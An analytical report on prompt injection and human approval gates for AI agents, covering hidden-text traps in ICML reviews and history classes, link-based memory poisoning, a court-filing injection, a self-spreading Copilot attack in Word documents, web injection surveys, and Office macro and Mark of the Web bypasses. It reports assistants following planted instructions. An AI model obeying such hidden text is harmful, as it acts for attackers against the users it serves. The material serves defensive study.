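Even a clear permission prompt works only if the user knows what the task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what information an imagined assistant could share. Some requests included data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this could happen. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it was not. An attacker who gets an agent to give a plausible reason for its request could exploit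 both tendencies.

### What applies to letting content in

These experiments mostly measured whether people approved actions or data sharing, or noticed a bad result afterwards. None measured how people decide what an agent may read. Claude Code's auto mode treats reading differently from actions. The agent can read files without approval from a person or the classifier, because reading does not change anything. According to Anthropic, a separate scanner checks what the agent reads for injected instructions and adds a warning for the model when it finds something suspicious.

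The results from Anthropic's testers apply most directly to an agent's requests to open a page or read a support ticket. These requests also interrupt people in the middle of a task, and nearly all of them are harmless. People would probably be even worse at judging them than the testers were at judging commands, since the testers could at least see the dangerous command on the screen.

The higher catch rates in the other approval studies are a less reliable guide to everyday use. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's, so people had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to how often most users would encounter a poisoned file.

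Attaching a file involves no such prompt, so the 97% approval rate does not measure how carefully people choose attachments. *Are You Sure?* found that people absorbed in a task rarely notice hidden manipulation, and this finding does apply to attachments. The worker who attaches the supplier's PDF wants a price comparison and will probably judge the agent by whether it produces one.

More information would probably help people decide what to let an agent read, but less is available at that stage. Software can show who sent the PDF and whether it contains hidden text. The best prompt in the invoice study showed the combined effect of the agent's actions, but software cannot show this before the agent has acted. This is a reason to keep a check on the agent's actions even if the check on what it reads works well.

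### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would give people an agent for their ordinary work over several weeks and randomly assign them to one of three designs. The agent would search mail and files by itself in the first, read only what people attached in the second, and ask before opening each item in the third. The researchers would plant a few altered files among the genuine ones, some with visible instructions and others with hidden ones. The instructions could be harmless, such as telling the agent to include a particular word in its answer.

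The researchers would record how many items reached the agent, how many of those were altered, how often people refused an altered item and how often the agent obeyed one. The earlier calculation of risk used these four quantities, and measuring them separately would show whether a gate works by reducing the number of items or by letting people inspect them. None of the studies of agents described here measured how much a gate reduces exposure, although that reduction provided almost all of the benefit in the calculation.

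Such an experiment would have to be large, because altered files must be rare to avoid making people unusually watchful. Each group would need to encounter about 200 altered files for researchers to distinguish a group that admits 90% of them from one that admits 80%. If one file in 200 were altered and each person handled 100 files, that would take about 400 people per group. The 15-month phishing experiment involved far more people, so a large employer could run one this size.

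## Records of hidden instructions that users passed to AI systems

Conference organisers and teachers have already run something close to parts of this experiment, though for a different purpose. They hid instructions in files, gave the files to people who were not supposed to use AI for the task, and looked for signs of the instructions in the work that came back. Most of the people they caught had attached a file or pasted text containing words they could not see. The results are directly relevant to human gates, which rely on the same act of a user passing material to an AI.

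### Planted phrases in papers under review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, received 24,661 papers in 2026. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies on language models. The conservative policy banned them. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers could state a preference, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

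Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they and the other organisers enforced the ban:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to anyone reading the page, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot also gave it the instruction.
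4. Software searched the finished reviews for the phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had only been reporting the hidden text.

The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they would wrongly flag even one review under the conservative policy.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They objected to detectors that look for a typical AI writing style, because these would repeatedly accuse an innocent person who writes like a model. Random phrases avoid this problem. In their tests, models included a planted fake citation in 98.6% of reviews on average, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. The ICML organisers tested newer models shortly before the submission deadline,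 and most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. Reviewers who knew what the phrases were would therefore have had a strong reason to remove them. They could have noticed the instruction in the PDF or the phrases in the model's answer, although the organisers had designed the instruction to be invisible and the phrases to be unremarkable.

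The reviewers had also received the files from the conference, a source they had little reason to doubt, so checking who had sent the PDFs would not have helped them.

The compliance rate of over 80% is weak evidence of how often a model would follow a more harmful hidden instruction, such as one to send out a company's contracts. Adding a phrase to a review fits naturally with a request to write one, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

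### Why the ICML figures give no miss rate

The 795 reviews show that people pass on hidden instructions, but not what share of people miss them. Calculating that share would require knowing how many reviewers gave a PDF to a model, including those who found the instruction and removed it.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, so the check flagged about 1.5% of them. The share of reviewers who let the phrases through, among those who uploaded a paper, could be anywhere from about 1.5%, if every reviewer uploaded one, to 100%, if only the flagged reviewers did.

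Many more reviewers used a model than the check caught. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 165 of 732 reviewers under the conservative policy (22.5%) admitted using one, even though the survey excluded those already caught. The check had flagged 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, or less than 5%. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which rated only about half of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as written by a person. Detectors often misjudge text that a person wrote and a model polished, so this figure is less reliable than the survey's.

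The reviewers who escaped the trap had not necessarily noticed it. Across both policies, the most common uses of a model were polishing the reviewer's own text (73.8% of users) and understanding the paper (66.5%). A reviewer who pastes in only their own draft does not give the model the PDF that contains the hidden instruction. Uploading the PDF to ask what a theorem means does pass on the instruction, but the phrases may never appear because the model is not writing a review.

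The hidden instructions probably reached models far more often than the flagged reviews indicate. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could upload papers to services that met certain privacy conditions, and 91.5% of those who answered the survey reported using a model. Yet the same check flagged only about 2.9% of their roughly 34,000 reviews.

Some people found the text. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to get around. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found them because he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents when reviewing, which displayed the hidden text. He initially rejected the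 first paper because he mistakenly thought its authors had planted the text to influence AI reviewers, as some researchers have done. He withdrew the objection when he found hidden text in a second paper.

### Two history courses

*I Set A Trap To Catch My Students Cheating With AI* describes a similar trap that Teague, a history teacher, used on a first-year class in 2025. He asked students to discuss the main points of a book about a planned rebellion of enslaved people in Virginia in 1800. Hidden text in the assignment asked for an essay "from a Marxist perspective", which had little to do with the book. Of the 122 papers he received, 33 followed the hidden request. Another 14 students admitted to using AI when he gave them the chance.

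Teague writes that ChatGPT had apparently asked the students whether it should include Marxism, and that they all said yes. One told him, "I thought it sounded smart." If this is accurate, the software did what the designers of approval prompts hope for. It picked out the odd instruction, put it in plain words and waited for an answer, but the students still approved it. At least eight came to his office to dispute the accusation, and none of them could explain what Marxism was.

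The students may have had a better reason to agree than Teague allows. The request came from the teacher's assignment, and a teacher is entitled to ask for any perspective. A student who assumed that ChatGPT had read the assignment correctly would naturally say yes. A worker might also agree if an agent asked whether to include current contract terms "as the supplier's document requests".

Teague does not mention seeing the conversations with ChatGPT or say how many students told him about the question. His story is therefore a suggestive example of a failed approval, but a weak basis for estimating how often approvals fail.

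The second case comes from Alcorn State University in Mississippi. AfroTech reports that Jason Gibson, a history professor, hid the word "Madagascar" in white type in a midterm question for two summer classes in 2026. The question asked students to compare the Industrial Revolution with the digital age, and Gibson found the word used in bizarre ways in the essays. By his account, 32 of the 35 students failed part of the exam because they had used AI to generate the entire answer and apparently had not proofread it.

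These classes are small enough to give a useful minimum for the share of students who let the hidden text through when they pasted the question into a chatbot. At most 35 students can have pasted Gibson's question, so if 32 pasted it and left the word in, the share is at least 91%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 27% for Teague's class and 1.5% for the ICML reviews, where it is almost useless. The maximum is 100% in all three cases.

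The teachers reported both classroom counts themselves, and a teacher who catches nearly everyone is more likely to attract attention than one who catches nobody. A student whose essay is flagged may also be innocent. AfroTech reports that Gibson adjusted one student's score after she said her device's dark mode had kept the hidden text from appearing. Dark mode can also make white text visible against a dark background, and a student who saw the word might include it, thinking it was part of the question.

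The students and reviewers were trying to save effort on work they were meant to do themselves. The worker with the supplier's PDF wants an accurate comparison and would probably read the result more carefully than they did. The worker might then notice a stray "Madagascar", but could not tell from the result that the agent had sent an email in the background.

Teague later gave the 47 students a second assignment, which also contained hidden text. Of the 36 who completed it, he caught one using AI. Being caught seems to have changed their behaviour, though some may simply have learned to check for hidden text or to write their own prompts.

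### Buttons that write the user's request

In February 2026, Microsoft described companies that use links to insert prompts into people's AI assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The link usually appears as a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

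Many assistants have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the company's instruction there, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user asks for a recommendation and has forgotten about the button.

As with the Reprompt link, one click is enough because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, and nothing in it identifies the company as its author. Users also have legitimate reasons to ask an AI to "remember this source", so the request looks like an ordinary preference.

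Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. They could get the necessary code from free tools marketed as a way to get more citations from AI. Because all of them were real businesses, avoiding suspicious websites would give a user little protection.

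The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not emails, clicks or affected users. Microsoft does not report how many links it examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Unlike the ICML cases, these prompts are attempts. For one to succeed, a person has to click the link, the assistant has to run the prompt and save the instruction, and the saved instruction has to change a later answer. Microsoft did not measure how often this happened to real users. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some techniques reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot.

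Users can read these prompts, unlike the hidden text in a PDF. Holding the pointer over the button shows the full web address, which contains the prompt, and the prompt may also appear in the chat. Microsoft advises people to check links this way and to review what their assistant has saved. But a person who clicks a button for a summary has little reason to study a long web address first.

An assistant could display the prompt and wait for the user to press send, which would give people a chance to read it. In the browser warning data, though, extra clicks did little to stop people. The assistant could also refuse to save anything to memory when a prompt came from a link, but it would need to keep track of the prompt's source after the click.

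### A court filing with too much white space

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer tried to influence any AI that might read motions in a Connecticut lawsuit. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes instructions in tiny white letters for AI models to agree with the filing. According to the decision quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), the plaintiff also instructed them to treat an earlier ruling by the court clerk as an error.

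The judge caught the hidden text after noticing unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The words were invisible in print but still took up space. Hidden text does not always leave such a gap, since an author can place it in a margin or in a part of the file that never appears on a page.

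The instruction had no effect on the case because the court does not use AI to review filings. The incident shows that someone tried the attack, but not whether a person would have passed the file to an AI. As an experiment, 404 Media gave the filing to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the motion. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it said it had noticed and ignored one. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT noticed the injection before ruling, because the question could have prompted it to find the text for the first time.

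The court pointed out a gap in Connecticut's rules on AI, which require people to verify a tool's output but do not address someone who manipulates its input. A lawyer who asks an assistant to summarise an opponent's filing, then checks every citation in the summary, would catch an invented case but might not notice that hidden text had slanted the summary.

The plaintiff said the instructions were an audit of the court's systems. The judge did not believe this, partly because the plaintiff had kept hiding text after a warning. The judge required future filings to be on paper. Bush and Gray describe the August 6 decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

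The penalty also works as a technical safeguard, because a printer puts no ink on the page for white text and a scan cannot recover it. But the plaintiff told 404 Media that light grey text could still survive printing and scanning. This is correct, and the same weakness affects software that protects users by reading an image of each page.

### Documents that pass the instructions on

In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), Håkon Måløy reports that hidden instructions could spread from one Word document to another through Copilot. Accepting files only from colleagues is therefore less safe than it would seem.

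The attack begins when an employee adds an outside document, such as a market analysis, as source material for a report. Hidden text in the analysis makes Copilot change figures in the report and copy the hidden text into it. The employee saves and shares the report. When a colleague uses it as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if nobody still has the original analysis.

Each employee deliberately chooses a relevant document, and the colleague's comes from inside the company. In the earlier calculation, choosing only colleagues' files reduced the risk because a smaller share of them were malicious. An attack that copies itself raises that share with every new report. A label that records only where a file was last saved also fails to reveal the attack, because the infected report did come from a colleague.

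Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. Microsoft's first fix, released on April 3 as part of a new editing feature, blocked the wording in the original report. On April 9, Måløy got the attack to work again with a different task. A second fix on July 14 replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including its spread between documents, on the newer GPT-5.6.

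It still worked when he published his findings on July 28, so he withheld the prompts. He advised users to review documents before giving them to Copilot and to review the results before sharing them. Users who review a document are unlikely to find text that Word does not display, but they could notice altered figures in the results if they know the correct ones.

Måløy's work is a demonstration, and he reports no real victims. It shows that Microsoft's two fixes addressed particular versions of the problem but left the underlying weakness in place.

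### When the assistant mentions what it found

An assistant that finds hidden text can tell the user about it, which partly makes up for the user not being able to see it. In Howard's algebra test, both Claude and Codex told the user. Codex wrote that it was treating the embedded notes for AI as content and not as instructions, but it solved the invisible sixth problem anyway. Neither assistant added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version of the quiz, so the hidden text was the likely cause.

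The assistants ignored the hidden requests that had little to do with algebra, such as one for a cryptographic signature, but accepted the one that looked like more of the same homework. This fits the ICML result, where the planted instruction asked for something that belonged in a review. An attacker who wanted data from the worker's mailbox might likewise describe the theft as a normal part of comparing suppliers.

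Howard's user received the warning with the completed answer. That was harmless for an algebra problem, but a warning is too late if an agent has already sent an email. ChatGPT reportedly asked Teague's students before it wrote anything, which is better, but they still said yes.

### Mail that the recipient would have ignored

The phishing emails that Barracuda analysed in October 2026 did not depend on the user giving them to the assistant. Mascellino reports that one campaign targeted both the person and the assistant. The email had a password-protected attachment for the person, with the password in the message, and hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary of the inbox present the message as legitimate or urgent.

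The sample came from a public-sector domain, and its sender and recipient addresses were the same, so it looked like internal mail. These features helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how often the hidden text worked.

A human gate would help here. The hidden text was most useful to the attacker when the recipient had overlooked the email, because the assistant could then bring it to their attention. It could not do so if it read only messages the user selected. As with EchoLeak, the attacker depended on software that read incoming mail without being asked. The gate would not protect a recipient who opened the email, found it confusing and asked the assistant to explain it.

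Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an assistant reads the mail. This would help in both situations, whether or not the recipient notices anything.

### How common hidden instructions are on the web

People found the cases described so far by planting a trap, investigating a product or noticing an attack. A survey of the web gives a better idea of how often an ordinary page contains such text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 crawl by the public archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. After checking the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

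At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages would have about a 0.8% chance of encountering at least one injection. The earlier calculation assumed one malicious item in every 1,000, more than 100 times as many. But people do not browse at random, and the injections were concentrated on 285 hosts (roughly, websites) and rarer on the most popular ones.

Using two more search services, the researchers collected 15,387 injections in all. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make AI systems produce garbage, while 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work. A further aim, found in 3,096 injections, was to expose bots, much as the conference organisers did. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an AI system's own instructions.

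These figures are a lower limit. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in images or in wording that resembles an ordinary request. The crawl also did not cover private emails and files, so it would not have found the supplier's PDF. Malicious injections on the web may have become more common since then, as Google reported a 32% increase between November 2025 and February 2026.

People could not see about 87% of the 15,387 injections. Most of the rest could not be classified because the injection or its page had disappeared by the time the researchers checked. Only 236 were visible, so about 98% of the injections they could classify were hidden, and careful reading of the pages would reveal almost none of the injections.

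However, users can keep out some hidden text by pasting a page's text into a chat instead of sharing its address. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as page metadata or the technical headers sent with a page. Pasting would normally leave all of these out, but an agent that opens the address may receive some of them, depending on what its software extracts. Pasting would still carry over some hidden text, such as white letters on a white background.

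The survey also tested how often 13 models followed the injections when asked to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats and 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text and 1.1% when given the page's HTML code. The smallest models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. The code can show that a passage is hidden, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. Pasting a page into a chat often removes the same clues.

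These rates are far below the 80% that the ICML organisers found. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but the wording of the instructions probably explains part of the gap. About 99% of the injections on the web openly told the model to abandon its task, whereas the ICML instruction asked for a small addition to the task the reviewer had already set.

### Where a gate would have made a difference

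Nearly all of these records involve people who passed hidden instructions to an AI system, because the traps could catch only those people. The records therefore can't be used to count the attacks that failed because a user never selected the file. The last column below gives a judgment about each case, and its entries can't be tallied to find how often users succeed as gatekeepers.

| Case | Act of the user | Could the user see the instruction? | Would a human gate have stopped it? |
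|---|---|---|---|
| ICML papers | Gave the PDF to a model | No | No, the reviewer chose the file |
| Teague's course | Gave the assignment to ChatGPT and reportedly approved the odd request | Not in the assignment, but ChatGPT reportedly asked about it | No |
| Alcorn State | Pasted the exam question | Not in the question, but the word appeared in the essay | No |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Clicked a link | Yes, in the web address and sometimes in the chat | Only if a click on a link did not count as permission |
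| Connecticut court filing | None at the court; 404 Media uploaded the file as a test | No, but the white space was visible | Not if a lawyer had attached the filing |
| Word, first report | Added an outside document as a source | No | No |
| Word, later reports | Added a colleague's report as a source | No | No |
| Howard's quiz | Attached the PDF | Not on the page, but both assistants mentioned it | No |
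| Phishing mail found by Barracuda | None; the assistant summarised the inbox | No | Yes, unless the recipient selected the email |
| Injections on web pages | Pasted the text or let an agent open the page | Very rarely | Often with pasting, which leaves out text the browser never displays |

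## Office macros: from a user's click to a label of origin

For years, users who received an Office document containing a macro (a program stored inside the document) could let it run with one click. Since 2022, Office for Windows has blocked macros in most files from the internet. It recognizes these files by a hidden label of origin that other software attaches when the file arrives. Security companies counted attacks before and after the change, and their counts offer evidence of what happens when software takes over a decision that users had been making.

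### The Enable Content button

A macro is a small program inside an Office file that automates routine work. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) gives the example of unmerging every merged cell in a spreadsheet with one click. Macros can also download and run malware.

By default, Office opened files with their macros turned off and showed a bar with an "Enable Content" button. Users could read and edit the document without clicking the button. If they clicked it, Office recorded the file as a trusted document, and its macros could run from then on.

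Attackers controlled the page users saw when deciding whether to enable macros. According to Sophos' *That didn't last*, malicious documents typically included instructions on which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it, and a believable reason to press it. Some showed only a picture with a false notice that an error had hidden the text, or that the document was protected and the button would unlock it. The button's name also helped attackers, because "Enable Content" sounds like a way to see a document, not to run a program. These clicks would fail the test for a sound endorsement because the attacker had influenced the decision to trust the file.

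Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. That figure counts detections, not infections, and there is little evidence on how often people clicked to enable macros in a malicious file. Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues tested the macro warning on users in *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (2021). Office had shown the warning for years by then, but they wrote that nobody had published such a study before.

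The 2016 feature let administrators block macros in files from the internet, but it was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security* calls it easy to enable in theory but not straightforward in practice, especially for small businesses and home users.

### How the Mark of the Web works

Office now relies on the Mark of the Web as its record of a file's origin. The mark began as a comment that Internet Explorer added to saved web pages, according to Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*. The comment made the browser apply the restrictions of the original site instead of the looser ones for local files. Microsoft later extended the mark to downloads and email attachments.

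Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, describes the current version on the blog text/plain (2016):

1. The browser or mail program that saves a file writes the mark, either directly or through a Windows function.
2. Windows keeps the mark in an alternate data stream, a hidden piece of data attached to the file. Disks formatted with NTFS, the usual Windows file system, support this, but many USB drives do not.
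3. The mark contains a number for the zone the file came from, such as 3 for the internet or 1 for an organisation's internal network. Since Windows 10, it can also include the file's web address and that of the page that linked to it.
4. Other programs read the mark when someone opens the file. Windows checks the reputation of a marked program before running it, and Office opens a marked document in Protected View, a restricted mode.

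The user does not have to do anything, and nothing in the process evaluates the content.

Some of the rules resemble those for integrity labels. If a file and the page that linked to it belong to different zones, Windows records the less trusted one. *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2022) adds that a mark can lower the trust a file gets from its location but must not raise it. A file on a trusted company server still counts as an internet file if it has an internet mark, while a remote file marked as local does not count as local.

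Recording where files came from can also expose what people have been reading. Lawrence explains that Microsoft originally left web addresses out of the hidden data for privacy reasons. Attackers had already found passwords by searching for the addresses in saved web pages. Firefox writes no origin data at all for downloads started in private windows, according to Mozilla's *Downloads*. A document downloaded that way would not trigger protections that depend on the mark.

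### The 2022 change

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) macros from the internet by default. VBA macros work across Office. Microsoft had already announced a block on XL4 macros, an older kind that works only in Excel. A Microsoft manager quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* said the company would "make it more difficult to trick users into running malicious code".

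The VBA block reached preview users on April 12, 2022. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* reports that Microsoft withdrew it in early July, citing unspecified negative feedback. Microsoft resumed the rollout on July 27 with clearer instructions for files on SharePoint and network shares, which suggests that the block had interfered with legitimate work. Customers on slower update schedules received it in October 2022 or January 2023.

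Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out how Office now handles a marked file that contains macros:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the same file's macros before the change, they still run.
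5. In all other cases, Office blocks them.

The new banner has a "Learn More" button but no "Enable Content" button. Users who still want the macros have to find the file in Windows, open its properties and tick "Unblock". An organisation's policy can keep the macros blocked even then. Users can therefore still override the label in many cases, but no longer with one click inside the attacker's document.

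Unblocking a file removes the mark that records that it came from the internet. A program that opens the file later cannot distinguish it from one the user wrote. It would be safer to keep the record of origin and store the user's approval separately, so that approving the file for one purpose did not remove the warning for all others. For example, a worker who needs to run the macros in a supplier's spreadsheet might still want an AI agent to treat its text as coming from outside.

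### The fall in macro attacks

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The company counts campaigns, which are groups of related malicious emails that its analysts have examined. Over the same period, attackers made more use of containers, which are files that hold other files, such as RAR archives and ISO disk images. They also sent more Windows shortcuts, small files that can start a program. Computer Weekly reported the approximate monthly counts:

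| Type of campaign | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 |
| Containers and shortcuts | About 70 | Close to 200 |
| Shortcuts alone | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 |

Proofpoint reports a 1,675% increase in shortcut campaigns, which implies only about four in October. The percentage fall in macro campaigns is more reliable because it starts from a larger number. Proofpoint counted almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or about 58 a month. October was therefore somewhat busier than average, but the drop to June would still be about 64% if measured from the 2021 average.

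The number of campaigns using containers and shortcuts rose by more than the number using VBA macros fell. Some campaigns may be counted in both groups, because a container can hold a document with macros. Even so, the counts are not evidence that attackers were sending less malware overall. They also do not measure how many people the attacks infected, which Microsoft's change was meant to reduce.

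### A fall that began before the block

Most of the VBA block's rollout came after Proofpoint's measurements ended in June. Many people could still have clicked "Enable Content" then, so the block can't have caused the whole fall by stopping macros on their computers. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers started working on ways around the block when Microsoft announced it. DeGrippo also saw no notable effect from the July pause.

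Other changes could account for part of the fall. Proofpoint's 66% includes XL4 macros, which Microsoft 365 had disabled by default by February 2022. A single criminal group can also affect the data. XL4 use rose sharply in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email that month.

The end of a large Emotet campaign may also explain part of an earlier fall in Office documents' share of malware downloads. Netskope's *Office Documents and Cloud Apps* found that the share was 20% before the campaign and nearly 50% during it. It returned to its earlier level in February 2022, after Microsoft's announcement but two months before the first preview users got the block.

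The attackers' choice of replacements is better evidence that the block mattered. Proofpoint points out that containers could keep the Mark of the Web from reaching the document inside, which would let attackers get around the new rule. Attackers also had another reason to use containers, since security software can find archives harder to inspect. But Wixey found a similar pattern in Sophos' data from April to September 2022, when detections of common Office formats fell and those of disk images rose, while those of ordinary archives such as ZIP files changed little for most of the period.

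The decline continued into 2023, when IBM recorded 93% less spam containing malicious documents with VBA macros than in 2022, and almost none after late March. By then the block was in place across the main versions of Office, so attackers had little reason to return to macros.

Attackers also moved away from disk images. By 2023, ISO files made up only 3% of the malicious containers and archives that IBM saw, probably because few people have a legitimate reason to email a disk image and filters can treat one as suspicious. Several groups tried attachments for Microsoft's note-taking program, OneNote, until the company restricted dangerous files inside them that spring. Attackers then relied more on web links and PDFs, which companies cannot block entirely because ordinary business depends on them. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes this experimentation largely to the macro block.

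### How files lose the mark

The mark protects a user only if every program that handles the file preserves it. The table below combines examples from text/plain, Wixey, Microsoft and Stevens (2025), in *Mark of the Web*.

| How the file reaches the user | Does the file they open have the mark? |
|---|---|
| Browser download to an NTFS disk | Normally |
| Copy from one NTFS disk to another | Yes |
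| Copy to a USB drive formatted with FAT32 | No |
| Extraction from a ZIP file with Windows Explorer | Normally, though flaws have prevented it |
| Extraction with 7-Zip, a free archive program | Depends on the version and settings |
| Download by OneDrive's synchronisation program | No |

A file inside an ISO image had no mark of its own, but a late 2022 update to Windows 11 made Windows treat the file as having the image's mark.

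A flaw in Windows' built-in ZIP extraction could leave files without the Mark of the Web. Will Dormann, a security researcher, found it in May 2022 and told Microsoft in July, according to Kolsek (2022), in *Free Micropatches For Bypassing "Mark of the Web" on Unzipped Files*. The flaw affected read-only files, according to Cribelar (2022), in *November 15 CISA KEV Breakdown*. Windows tried to write the mark after the extracted file was already read-only, so the write failed and the file opened without a warning. text/plain advises developers to write the mark before they make a file read-only. Microsoft fixed the flaw in November, after criminals had used it to spread ransomware.

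Bill Demirkapi of Microsoft said that ways around the mark "do not typically meet" the company's bar for a security fix, but that it could make exceptions for those that attackers were using, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches MotW Zero-Day Exploited for Malware Delivery*.

7-Zip added support for the mark in June 2022 but left the feature off by default. It could still lose the mark when one archive was inside another. *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability on Windows platforms* (Coopersmith, 2025) reproduces the developer's explanation that the program did not pass the mark on to files extracted from the inner archive. Version 24.09 fixed this on November 30, 2024, and the public advisory followed in January 2025.

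Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411* describes attackers using the 7-Zip flaw against Ukrainian organisations by September 2024. Some of their emails came from government accounts they had taken over, so a recipient who checked the sender would have found a genuine address. A working mark would have been more reliable here than a person's judgment of the sender, because it would have correctly shown that the files came from the internet, whoever appeared to have sent them.

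Files that users copied and pasted from certain web-based shared folders also did not receive the mark, according to Girnus's *CVE-2024-38213* (2024). Microsoft issued a patch in June 2024, but 0patch's *Analysis of a Flaw in Microsoft's Patch for "copy2pwn" (CVE-2024-38213)* found that it did not work. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Dropbox Desktop Folder Sharing Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability* (2024) reported that Dropbox's desktop program did not mark files synchronised from an untrusted account's shared folder either.

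These failures are serious because Windows generally treats a file without a mark as local. When a document lost its mark inside a container, Office could go back to offering "Enable Content", which returned the decision to a user who didn't know that anything had failed. Office cannot easily treat every unmarked file as hostile, because users' own documents have no mark either. An AI product has more control over what enters the model's context, so it could treat anything without a label as untrusted.

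### Why the comparison only goes so far

Office can block a macro without hiding the document, because the macro is a separate object in the file. A worker who opens a supplier's spreadsheet can usually read the prices without running the macro. Yee wanted the same distinction between viewing and running for email attachments. Microsoft could therefore set a strict default without stopping people from reading their mail, but even that default caused enough trouble that Microsoft paused it.

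The hidden instruction in the supplier's PDF has no such boundary, because the instruction and the prices are both text. Software can remove text that is invisible on the page, but it cannot reliably identify a visible request for contract terms and block only that. If it blocked all outside text, the agent could not compare the prices. Prompt injection also works through PDFs, web pages and ordinary email, which attackers turned to because companies could not block them.

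The macro figures also do not prove that people resist an override once it takes more effort. In the browser studies, extra clicks did little to stop users, and ClickFix victims follow several steps to run a stranger's command. Wixey expected attackers to try persuading people to remove the mark. They may have moved on mainly because other methods were easier, in which case they never pushed users to tick "Unblock" as hard as they had pushed them to click "Enable Content". Replacing a product's approval button with a hidden setting might not reduce attacks as much.

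A label could be lost at many more points when an agent handles the text. The Mark of the Web is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a chat. An agent may extract text from a PDF, summarise it, save part of the summary to memory and use that memory in a new document. Each step creates new text, and the software has to pass the label on, as archive programs do when they extract a file. In Måløy's attack on Word, for example, a mark on the original document would not have protected the colleague who used the infected report unless Copilot had copied the mark to that report.

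## Origin labels that the model is trained to respect

Unlike the Mark of the Web, a label inside the model's input could stay with a paragraph that someone copies into a chat. It would help only if the model had learned to treat labelled text differently. Developers have tried tags around whole messages, marks around individual passages and a signal attached to every token. In each case, software has to assign the labels, and pasted text is the hardest to classify.

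### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

The simplest origin labels are the tags that separate system, user and tool messages. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text that a tool returns. The model trains on examples in which messages conflict and learns to follow the more privileged one.

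OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, contains a more detailed ranking:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set
3. Instructions from the developer
4. Instructions from the user
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override
6. Content with no authority, including tool outputs, attachments, images and quoted text

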